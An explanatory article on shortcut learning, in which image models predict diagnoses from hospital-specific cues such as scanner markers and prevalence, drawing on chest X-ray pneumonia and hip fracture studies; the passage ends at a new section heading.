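# Shortcut learning and models' hidden dependence on where they were trained

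## What shortcut learning is and how it stays hidden

Shortcut learning is a failure of machine learning in which a model gets right answers by using a rule that works only on data resembling its training data. The model may be a neural network that sorts chest X-rays into healthy and diseased, a formula that predicts which patients will die, or a language model that classifies product reviews. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match the correct answers, called labels, on as many training examples as possible. It doesn't specify how the model should reach those answers, so if a mark in the corner of the X-rays tends to appear with the disease, the model can learn to predict disease from the mark.

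A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the usual tests but breaks down under different or harder conditions. This definition, which later surveys build on, comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper's examples include classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that identified the hospital from a metal token on the scan. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) lists other names for the phenomenon, including spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but took its answers from the questioners' faces, and failed when it could not see them.

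A *cue* is any feature of the input that a model can use to predict the answer. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. The *training context* is the set of sites, devices, patients, working practices and labelling habits that produced the training data. A model has *context dependence* when it relies on a relation between cue and answer that holds in its training context but may not hold elsewhere. Usually nobody documents this dependence, because nobody chose it or knows about it.

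Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues use the example of sorting bird photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the background predicts the class in the world as well as in the dataset. A photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures predicts the class only in the dataset. Both cues are shortcuts if the aim is to classify birds by their own characteristics. If the aim were to classify them by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and plumage would be spurious.

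Stricter definitions exist, but they don't fully agree, and according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field has no unified formal definition yet. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, and during deployment it carries none. This definition leaves out cues whose relation to the answer reverses in deployment, since a reversed cue is still informative. The looser wording of Geirhos and colleagues covers both cues that become uninformative and cues that reverse.

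### A worked example

Suppose a hospital supplies 1,000 chest X-rays for training, 500 from patients with a lung disease and 500 from patients without it. One of the hospital's machines prints a small letter in the corner of its images, and staff use that machine mostly for patients on a ward. The letter appears on 450 of the images from patients with the disease and 50 of the others. Its presence or absence therefore matches the diagnosis for 900 of the 1,000 images.

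The model can learn two simple rules. The first uses only the letter and labels every image that has it as diseased. The second uses only the lungs and is right 85% of the time, in this hospital or any other. On the training data, the first rule makes 100 mistakes and the second makes 150, so a procedure that minimises mistakes favours the first. Combining the rules does not improve accuracy. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 220 of the 1,000 images, and the letter rule is right on about 135 of those. The model is therefore most accurate when it follows the letter in every disagreement, which leaves the lungs with no influence.

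| Source of the test images | Letter agrees with diagnosis | Rule that reads the letter | Rule that reads the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same hospital | 90% of cases | 90% correct | 85% correct |
| A hospital where letter and disease are unrelated | 50% of cases | 50% correct | 85% correct |
| A hospital where the relation is reversed | 10% of cases | 10% correct | 85% correct |

The case in the last row could occur in practice, because a second hospital might use the lettered machine for routine check-ups and another machine on its wards.

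Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed something very close to this with handwritten digits. They coloured each digit red or green and trained a network to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. *Fishr* (2021) gives the figures. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a rule based on shape alone could reach only 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of one batch of training images, 80% of the other, and 10% of the test images. A network trained in the ordinary way classified mainly by colour, so it did well on both training batches but worse than guessing on the test images.

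### Why an internal test does not show it

Developers normally split their data at random, train on one part and hold back another for testing. This gives them an *internal test*, which uses new data from the same sources as the training data. In the example, an internal test on 1,000 new images gives the letter rule a score of 90%, give or take about one percentage point. With 100,000 images, the score stays around 90% and the margin shrinks to a tenth of a point. The larger test measures the rule's score more precisely but does not expose the shortcut. A developer who chose between the two rules by internal score would choose the letter rule.

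An internal test does catch *overfitting*, in which a model has in effect memorised its training examples. An overfitted model might get every training image right and then do little better than guessing on new images from the same hospital. Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in a nested order according to the tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules fit the training data but fail on new data from the same source. Shortcuts pass both tests but fail on data from elsewhere, and the intended rule passes all three.

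Researchers illustrated shortcut learning with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task by at least three rules: judge by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or judge by position. All three work equally well on new pictures made in the same way, so testing on such pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers changed the positions, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had been judging by position.

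The hospital's own images contain some evidence against the letter rule. The rule scores 100% on the 900 images where the letter and diagnosis agree and 0% on the 100 where they disagree. On a *matched test set*, in which the suspected cue is equally common in diseased and healthy images, the rule scores only 50%. To build one, a developer would keep the 100 disagreeing images and add 50 diseased images with the letter and 50 healthy ones without it. But the developer would have to suspect the letter already to do this. And if the letter had agreed with the diagnosis in every case, there would be no disagreeing images to keep.

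The same problem occurs in current robotics. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) deals with robot models that receive a camera image and an instruction in words. If an irrelevant object was always in view during a particular task in training, the model can take the object as its cue and ignore the instruction. Ordinary tests keep the same pairings, so the robot appears to follow instructions. The shortcut shows up only when testers swap the pairings, asking for one task while the other task's object is in view.

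An *external test*, which uses data from sources that played no part in training, is a better but still incomplete check. The letter rule would also score 90% at a third hospital that used the lettered machine as the first one does. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simple classifier, that the same trained model can work in one place and fail in another. During training, the classifier switches to the shortcut once the shortcut's average correlation with the answer passes a threshold. On a new dataset, it then does worse than a stable rule only if the correlation there is below that threshold, and worse than chance only if the correlation is negative.

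Shortcut learning may be even harder to detect after deployment. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that images in real use come without verified answers, which makes a model's performance difficult or impossible to assess.

### When a score falls for other reasons

Most medical results are reported as an *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. In the worked example, the letter rule has an AUC of 0.90 at the site where it was trained, 0.50 where the letter and the disease are unrelated, and 0.10 where the relation is reversed.

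*Prevalence* is the share of cases in a dataset that have the condition, and a change in it can change a model's score even when the model uses no shortcut. Suppose a model flags 90% of diseased patients and clears 80% of healthy ones. If 500 of 1,000 patients are ill, it correctly flags 450 and wrongly flags 100, for an accuracy of 85%. If only 50 are ill, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 190, and its accuracy falls to 80.5%. Its ability to separate ill from healthy patients and its AUC are the same in both cases. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) calls the resulting distortions a widespread threat, since accuracy is among the most common measures in medical image analysis.

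Castro and colleagues name four more ways datasets can differ. Patients may differ in age, sex or habits; the disease may look different in the body; scanners and protocols may vary; and annotators may apply different standards. A change in scanner hurts a model only if the model depends on something the scanner alters, whereas a change in labelling standards lowers the score of any model, even one that reads the lungs perfectly.

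Differences in labelling are a serious rival explanation for chest X-rays. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, trained models on several large public collections and tested each on the others, after resetting every model's decision threshold for the data at hand. Some findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, carried over well, but others did not. They argue that a difference in the images alone should not produce such an uneven pattern, and they attribute it to differences in what the labels mean. When other teams relabelled images from the collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), agreement with the original pneumonia labels was as low as 10% on a scale where 100% is complete agreement. Cohen and colleagues suggest including the data source in the name of a model's output,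 as in "NIH Pneumonia". The relabelling is strong evidence for their explanation, but the uneven pattern is weaker evidence because a shortcut can also affect one disease and not another.

In practice these causes occur together. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven standard network designs on each of four public collections. One design trained on the NIH images reached an AUC of 0.921 on held-back NIH images but 0.516, close to guessing, on images from Stanford. Two designs trained on the Stanford images had similar AUCs on held-back Stanford images, 0.816 and 0.831, but on a Spanish collection the first scored 0.880 and the second 0.543. These were single training runs, and the Spanish test set had only about five cases of one of the six findings, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, no one could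 have predicted a gap that wide from the scores on Stanford images.

Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network to identify which of the four collections an image came from. It was right about 98% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the images contain clear cues to their origin. This does not show that the diagnostic models used those cues. Unreliable labels or differences between patients could also lower a model's score on an external test. Two radiologists disagreed with many of the labels in a sample they checked, and one collection has an unusually large share of intensive-care patients. A lower score on an external test is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but other evidence is needed to identify one.

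### Explanation methods

An *explanation method* is a procedure meant to show what a trained model's output depends on. Five kinds matter for shortcuts.

A *heatmap* scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output and displays the scores as colours over the image. If a model uses the letter rule, the corner should score highly. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, warn that a few sensible-looking heatmaps prove little, because the images used may not contain the cue.

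Concept scores measure how strongly a model's output responds to a concept, such as "striped" or "has a letter in the corner". A person specifies the concept by supplying examples with and without it, so the method cannot score a concept that nobody has thought to specify.

Some methods return influential training examples, which are the training cases that most shaped a particular prediction. If the training images returned for a doubtful image all bear the same letter, a viewer who notices this has a clue that the model may be relying on the letter.

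A *counterfactual image* is an image altered just enough to change the model's output. Comparing it with the original shows what the model responds to. For the letter rule, the altered image would show the same lungs with a letter added or removed.

Other models are simple enough that anyone can see which inputs count and by how much. One example is a points score, in which each fact about a patient adds or subtracts a fixed amount. But the points do not show why an input predicts the outcome, or whether it would do so in another hospital.

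### Three separate questions

An experiment can settle whether a model relies on a cue, because this is a question about the model's behaviour. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) take images that lack the cue and that the model does not already place in the class associated with it. They add the cue and count how many images the model then moves into that class. A model that followed the letter rule would move all of them. The researchers could run this test because they worked with *planted cues*, shortcuts that experimenters insert on purpose so that the right explanation is known.

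Someone who suspects that a model relies on the letter can test this by building a matched test set, erasing the letter from some images, or viewing heatmaps for images that have it. Nearly every tool works better when there is a specific cue to check.

An *unknown cue* is a shortcut that the person inspecting the model does not suspect in advance. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. People are poor at imagining such cues, partly because they assume that a good score comes from solving the task as a human would. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that surprised researchers by seeming to distinguish colours in a maze despite their weak colour vision, when they were actually smelling the paint.

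The third question has two parts, whether explanations contain any information about an unknown cue and whether a person can use that information. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) examines only the first part and finds that explanations contain a significant amount. If viewers notice nothing wrong in a set of heatmaps, the heatmaps may contain no trace of the shortcut, or they may contain one that the viewers cannot recognise.

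## Pneumonia on chest X-rays from three hospital systems

In 2018, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues at Mount Sinai hospital in New York and elsewhere tested whether a network trained to find pneumonia on one hospital's chest X-rays would work on another's. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before for X-ray networks. Their paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 frontal X-rays from three hospital systems, which differed greatly in how often an image was labeled "pneumonia".

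| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | Mean age | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 47 | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63 | 14,515 (34.2%) |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 50 | 39 (1.0%) |

The team took DenseNet-121, a standard image network pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on X-rays shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. This reproduced CheXNet, an earlier pneumonia detector with published results on NIH images. The team trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They held back a fifth of the patients at these two sites for internal tests and kept all the Indiana images for external tests.

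| Training images | AUC on internal test | AUC on external tests |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

Three of the five external scores were significantly lower than the same model's internal score: those of the NIH-trained model at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai-trained model at NIH, and the pooled model at Indiana. The drop at Indiana would matter a good deal in a clinic. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the pooled model wrongly flagged 29% of images without pneumonia in its internal test and 77% at Indiana.

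The pooled model's 0.931 on its two home hospitals together is the unusual score, so its fall to 0.815 at Indiana is weak evidence that the move to a new hospital hurt it. In fact, 0.815 was the best of the three scores at Indiana. When the team tested the pooled model on each home hospital separately, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the models trained at each site alone. It can reach 0.931 on the combined images only if comparing images from different hospitals is much easier for it than comparing images from the same hospital.

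### Why it pays to know the hospital

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient has pneumonia, given an image and the hospital it came from, are a product of two factors:

*odds of pneumonia = odds of pneumonia at that hospital × strength of the evidence in the image*

The starting odds of pneumonia were 14,515 to 27,881, or about 0.52, at Mount Sinai and 1,353 to 110,767, or about 0.012, at NIH. The odds were therefore about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai. Suppose that, at each hospital, the way the lungs look in an image is five times as common among patients with pneumonia as among other patients. Evidence of that strength multiplies the odds by five, which raises them to 2.6 at Mount Sinai, a probability of 72%, but only to 0.06 at NIH, a probability of 6%.

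A network trained on both collections therefore makes smaller errors on the pooled data if it identifies the hospital and starts from the odds of pneumonia there. It does best by combining this cue with the evidence in the lungs, unlike in the worked example of the printed letter, where the best rule ignored the lungs.

After outside review of the study, the team checked how far the hospital alone would go. They ranked images only by the average prevalence at their hospital, ignoring everything in the picture, and got an AUC of 0.861 on the joint NIH and Mount Sinai test set. The prevalences explain why. Of all the pneumonia images at the two sites, 91.5% came from Mount Sinai. Of all the images without pneumonia, 79.9% came from NIH. Now draw one image of each kind at random and rank Mount Sinai above NIH:

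- In 73.1% of draws (0.915 × 0.799), the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so the ranking is right.
- In 1.7% of draws (0.085 × 0.201), it is the other way round and the ranking is wrong.
- In the remaining 25.2%, both images are from the same hospital. They tie, and AUC counts a tie as half.

The total is 0.731 + 0.126, or 0.857. This differs slightly from 0.861 because the test patients were not perfectly representative of all the patients. The published accuracy figures imply a prevalence near 36% among Mount Sinai's test images, which brings the total to about 0.86.

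The same arithmetic accounts for the pooled model's 0.931. A model that sorted images first by hospital, then ranked them within each hospital as well as the pooled model did, would get all of the 73.1% right, plus 80.5% of the pairs within Mount Sinai (18.4% of draws) and 73.3% of the pairs within NIH (6.8% of draws). That gives a score of 0.929.

The published AUCs imply that the pooled model ranked about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals correctly, compared with about 89% for the model trained only at Mount Sinai and 79% for the one trained only at NIH. The two single-hospital models also tended to score Mount Sinai's images higher, perhaps because its patients were sicker, but they could not have learned that an image from Mount Sinai was much more likely to be labelled pneumonia.

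Information about which hospital an X-ray came from does not help at a single new hospital, because multiplying every patient's odds by the same number leaves their order, and so the AUC, unchanged. But a network that gets much of its score from identifying the hospital may learn less about lungs. It may also respond to ordinary variation among the new hospital's images as if it were a difference between NIH and Mount Sinai, and raise or lower some patients' predicted risks for no medical reason.

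### An experiment on the prevalence gap

The ordinary comparisons can't separate this effect from other differences between hospitals, so the team built five artificial training collections. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, and equal prevalence in men and women. The collections differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), reports the full results. The third column below is calculated from the prevalences in the same way as the 0.857 above.

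| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC from sorting by hospital alone | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two hospitals had the same prevalence, the internal and external scores were nearly equal. When one hospital had at least nine times the prevalence of the other, the internal score was higher and the external score, measured at Indiana, was lower, regardless of which hospital had more cases. All five collections contained the same mixture of scanners and were labelled by the same methods, so differences in scanners and labelling alone cannot explain the pattern. Those differences lowered the external score only when the network could use them to predict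 the diagnosis.

This is the study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The evidence is stronger for the rise in the internal scores than for the fall at Indiana, where the 95% confidence intervals for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819) and the most unbalanced network (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. In the most unbalanced collections, 99% of the pneumonia cases also came from one hospital, and a network trained on pneumonia cases from only one hospital may recognise the disease less well at a third, even if it never uses the hospital as a cue. That could account for part of the fall at Indiana, but hardly for the rise in the internal scores.

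### What the activation maps showed

A network can use the hospital as a clue to pneumonia only if it can recognise the hospital from the X-ray. The team trained a separate network solely to identify the hospital system. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. They then used *class activation maps*, a kind of heatmap, to see which parts of the images influenced its predictions.

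1. The network passes the image through many layers of small filters. The last of these layers divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 regions and records, for each region, how strongly each of many learned features is present.
2. To classify the image, the network normally averages each feature over all 49 regions, multiplies the averages by learned weights and adds them up. This gives one score for each hospital.
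3. Averaging and weighted adding can be done in either order. So one can apply the weights to each region first, and obtain a separate set of hospital scores for every region. The average of the 49 regional scores is the score for the whole image.
4. Zech and colleagues converted each region's three scores into probabilities, as if that region were the only evidence about where the image came from.

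On 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The count ranged from 21 to 49 per image. The corners were especially informative. There the network had picked up the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. These tokens differed between hospitals.

The published pictures of individual X-rays can mislead because they show the token as a bright spot on a mostly dark image. The team subtracted the average score from every region, so only regions well above the average stand out. If 48 regions score 5 and the corner scores 8, the corner looks bright and the rest look empty, even though each of them also points firmly to the same hospital. A common way of making heatmaps has a similar effect. It discards negative scores and then rescales the rest so that the lowest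 becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, as described in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026). A heatmap made this way shows which regions matter most relative to one another, but not whether the other regions would have been enough for the model to make the same prediction.

Cropping out the token would therefore not have hidden which hospital an X-ray came from. The regional scores alone don't quite prove this, because each region's features also draw on neighbouring parts of the image. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested the idea more directly by training networks to identify which of four public collections, including the NIH collection, an X-ray came from. They cropped every image to the lungs and put black patches over the two top corners, where markers usually sit. Their best network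 was still right 99.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It was right 99.0% of the time when everything except the lung and heart tissue was removed, and 88.6% when given only the outlines of the organs, drawn as white lines on black.

Dack and Dai attribute most of this to brightness and fine texture. When they randomly shuffled all the pixels of the cropped images, destroying every shape, the score fell to 62.5%, still far above chance. Differences in brightness and texture may come from the scanner, the image processing or the way a collection stored its files, all of which Zech and colleagues had already suggested. Cropping can't remove these cues because they lie in the same pixels as the disease.

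Another network told X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards apart from those of its emergency department without an error in 6,254 test images, all taken with portable scanners. Pneumonia was more common in the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. The two sets of images differed visibly, but the researchers noticed this only after the perfect score gave them a reason to look through the images themselves. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed, and those images also carried distinctive text.

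### Did the model read markers instead of lungs?

In the study, the maps that highlighted metal tokens came from a network trained only to identify the hospital, so its use of hospital markers is unsurprising. The study contains no map of the pooled pneumonia model, and nobody erased the tokens to see whether that model's answers changed. Retellings often confuse the two networks and describe a pneumonia detector that relied on metal tokens instead of lungs. Geirhos and colleagues give roughly that version. Mount Sinai's press release, *Artificial Intelligence May Fall Short When Analyzing Data Across Multiple Health Systems*, stated that the networks "cheated at their predictive task" by relying on the prevalence at the training institution, and it is right about prevalence.

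The pneumonia model also seems to have used the lungs, judging by its scores. Within a single hospital, knowing which hospital an X-ray came from gives an AUC of 0.5. The pooled model reached 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so it must have used other information there.

Part of that could come from local cues such as the scanner. But sorting Mount Sinai's images by whether they came from the wards or the emergency department gives an AUC of only about 0.51, barely better than chance. Ranking the portable images above all the rest would give roughly 0.60, if the two departments' prevalences hold for the whole collection. A good deal of the result could therefore come from the lungs, but also from the patient's age or visible medical equipment. A *matched test set*, like those in the hip fracture study in the next section, would have narrowed this down.

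In the blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, John Zech, the study's first author, shows maps from a disease model trained only on NIH images. On X-rays with an enlarged heart, the model gave weight to the heart but also to the word "PORTABLE" and the side marker. On one X-ray with pneumonia, it gave negative weight to two of the most suspicious parts of the lung and positive weight to the lower edges of the picture. It estimated a 5% chance of pneumonia, which was still higher than its estimates for 97% of the images in the collection.

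The word "PORTABLE" on an X-ray is associated with disease, probably in most hospitals, because staff take portable X-rays of patients too ill to leave their beds. An external test would therefore not expose a model that relied on the word. Zech could not measure how much this cue mattered, because the NIH collection does not record which images came from portable machines. A handful of maps can suggest that a model uses a cue, but measuring the size of its effect requires other evidence.

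In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) measured networks' dependence on site by deliberately linking site to disease. They combined NIH images with a Spanish collection and trained networks to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from the Spanish hospital, but in the test 90% came from NIH. The AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 when site and disease were unrelated. A rule that used only the site would have scored 0.10, so the networks were still relying partly on the heart's appearance.

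The result was much worse for pneumonia. When the researchers tied the disease to the direction of the X-ray beam, front to back or back to front, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.20. The difference is probably because an enlarged heart is easy to see and pneumonia often is not. In his post, Zech makes the same guess about his own maps, that networks rely more on outside cues when the signs of a disease are hard to find.

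Viviano and colleagues also trained networks to ignore everything outside the relevant anatomy, and checked whether this moved the heatmaps to the right place. In the pneumonia experiment, one method raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap between the heatmap and the diseased area fell from 5% to 2%. Across all the real X-ray experiments, networks with better heatmaps did not reliably do better on the shifted test images. The researchers at first assumed that heatmaps could diagnose this kind of failure, but came to doubt it. They acknowledge that their datasets were small and the shifts extreme, but the result is what one would expect if a cue can lie inside the lungs as well as outside them.

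That is also a reason to be cautious about newer methods that train the heatmap directly. Batchuluun and colleagues add a second network that compares each heatmap with an outline of the lungs and penalises the classifier when the two differ. They report heatmaps more concentrated on the lungs and better test scores. But they split a single public database into training and test images, and a classifier can recognise the source of an image from lung tissue alone, so a heatmap confined to the lungs does not rule out that the classifier is relying on the source.

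### Few cases and different labels

Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the pooled model's score there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. The model trained at NIH scored 0.725 at Indiana, which was not significantly below its internal score of 0.750, but the interval ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so the data are also consistent with a considerable drop. The two comparisons that found no significant difference are therefore weak evidence that those models transferred well.

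The label "pneumonia" also meant something different at each site. At Indiana, curators read the radiologists' reports and assigned labels by hand, while NIH used a program with handwritten rules. For Mount Sinai, the team trained a program on 405 reports they had labelled themselves, counting an image as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Tested on 122 of those reports, the program found 34 of the 41 positive ones and wrongly marked 7 of the 81 negative ones as positive. At that rate, false positives alone would give the label to about 9% of patients without pneumonia, several times the prevalence at NIH.

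Some of the 43-fold difference in odds therefore came from labelling. Some reflected a real difference between patients, since most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable images of inpatients, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. The team could not say how much each contributed. The network was trained to predict the label whatever it meant, but the distinction matters to doctors because a model that has learned one hospital's labelling habits will reproduce them elsewhere.

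### Newer tests at new hospitals

Later studies report very different results for chest X-ray models at new hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan, discussed in the previous section, found some of the widest gaps between internal and external scores. Their networks did worst on Stanford's images. Networks trained in Boston, at NIH or in Spain all scored between 0.48 and 0.65 there, whichever of the seven designs they used. Those trained in Boston scored 0.76 to 0.89 internally but only 0.50 to 0.58 at Stanford. The same program had labelled the Boston and Stanford images, so different labelling software can't explain the drop.

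Sharper images may help somewhat. Zech and colleagues suspected that shrinking X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels removes signs of disease and so pushes networks towards other cues. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with different pretraining at several resolutions, using 816,183 X-rays from seven collections. For adult patients, DINOv3, a recent network pretrained on unlabelled pictures, was the best starting point at 512 by 512 pixels, and the gains were largest for small abnormalities. It kept this advantage in tests at other institutions, although all the networks could still have lost accuracy there.

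A model with a good AUC at a new hospital can still perform poorly there, because a clinic also needs a threshold. Rafferty and Rajan set their thresholds on images from the training hospital and left them unchanged, as a hospital that buys a finished model might. The Stanford-trained network had an AUC of 0.88 on the Spanish images, but at the old thresholds it correctly cleared only 10% of the negative cases, on average across the six findings. The odds formula predicts this pattern when a model uses starting odds that are wrong for the new hospital, because it still ranks the patients well but gives them the wrong probabilities. Other changes in the images can produce the same pattern.

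Results are more moderate for models on their way into clinics. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026), a clinical trial protocol, reports a test of the trial's models on 1,092 outside X-rays. Specialist radiologists at a Brazilian hospital had read 586 of them twice. The AUC was 0.96 for a collapsed lung, 0.95 for an enlarged heart and 0.84 for tuberculosis. It was lowest, at 0.81, for atelectasis, in which part of a lung has lost its air, and the model found only 55% of those cases.

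## Hip fractures and collapsed lungs: cues left by hospital routine and treatment

A model can pick up cues from the way staff sort patients within one hospital system, as well as from differences between hospitals. Zech and colleagues had already seen that Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used different scanners. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues changed which images they tested a hip fracture model on to measure how far it depended on such cues. They did not use heatmaps or any other explanation method.

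The team collected 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. The images came from 12 scanners in emergency departments, wards and outpatient clinics. A program that processed the radiologists' notes labeled 779 of the X-rays (about 3%) as showing a fracture. The team also gathered five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about hospital process, such as the scanner, the department, the technician and the priority of the order.

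Models given only the image predicted fracture and all 19 of these variables better than chance. They told the two most common scanners apart with an AUC of 1.00, and predicted whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79) about as well as they predicted fracture (0.78). Most of the 19 variables were associated with fracture, so a model could use them as cues. A formula that used hospital-process variables without the image predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

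### How matching works

The image model's 0.78 could come from the fracture itself or from cues that accompany fractures. To find out which, the team left the model unchanged and built matched test sets:

1. They took all 207 fracture images from the test data, which contained 5,970 images.
2. They compared each fracture image with every image without a fracture on a chosen list of variables, such as age and sex. Gower's method, which they used for this, scores the difference on each variable from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible) and averages the scores.
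3. They paired each fracture image with the most similar image without a fracture, never using an image twice.
4. They calculated the model's AUC on the selected images.

Suppose 80% of fracture patients but only 20% of other patients have their X-ray on scanner A, and a model only recognises scanner A. If we draw one image with a fracture and one without at random, the model ranks them correctly in 64% of draws, wrongly in 4%, and ties in 32%, which gives an AUC of 0.80. After matching, 80% of the images without a fracture also come from scanner A. The model is then right in 16% of draws and wrong in 16%, so its AUC is 0.50. A model that used only the bone would keep its score, as long as the matched patients' bones were no harder to read.

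The table shows the real model's results. The last column comes from the preprint by Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), which has the same title.

| Variables matched | AUC (95% interval) | Images without a fracture wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None, full test set | 0.78 (0.74–0.81) | 26% |
| None, random selection | 0.77 (0.73–0.82) | 23% |
| Age and sex | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) | 34% |
| All five patient traits | 0.67 (0.62–0.72) | 45% |
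| Patient traits and hospital process | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) | 63% |

The random selection rules out the smaller test set as the cause of the drop. The model found about three-quarters of the fractures in every row because the fracture images were the same each time. But it wrongly flagged more of the other images as they became more similar to the fracture images in patient age, symptoms, scanner and other factors.

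Matching on age and sex alone would have missed almost all of the problem. The effects of the later steps are harder to separate, because matching on patient traits also evened out the odds of fracture between the two most used scanners. This is probably because staff send patients with different symptoms to different machines. So the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 doesn't measure the effect of patient traits alone.

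### What the fracture model could learn

Badgeley and colleagues conclude that their model predicted fractures from the associated variables rather than from the fractures themselves. Their design made this likely. They used a network pretrained on everyday photographs and kept its image features fixed. They shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which can erase a fine break. They then condensed the network's 2,048 features into the ten numbers that captured the most variation between images, and trained a simple formula on them.

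The scanner was the largest source of variation between the images and the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers. The formula therefore had a lot of information about the scanner and perhaps very little about fractures. The team accepted these simplifications to train and compare many models quickly. Their result shows that a model with almost no ability to recognise fractures can score 0.78 on an internal test. We can conclude less from it about networks whose features all adapt to the task during training.

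The ten numbers contained useful information beyond the recorded variables. A formula that used patient traits and hospital process had an AUC of 0.87, and adding the image raised it to 0.91. The extra information could have been signs of a fracture or cues that the hospital's records did not capture.

Badgeley and colleagues argue that a system working without a doctor can benefit from patient and process information, whether or not anyone knows that it uses this information. That seems too generous, because the benefit lasts only as long as the hospital keeps the same routines. A new scanner or a new rule for emergency patients could remove it without warning.

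The researchers are more concerned about doctors combining the model's score with other evidence. Suppose a recent fall triples the odds of a fracture, and the model's score already reflects the fall. A doctor who assumes the score reflects only the bone, and then adjusts for the fall, multiplies the odds by nine instead of three. In a simulation, combining the image score with patient traits as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both together. This small loss came entirely from not knowing what information the score already contained.

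### A fracture model that passed

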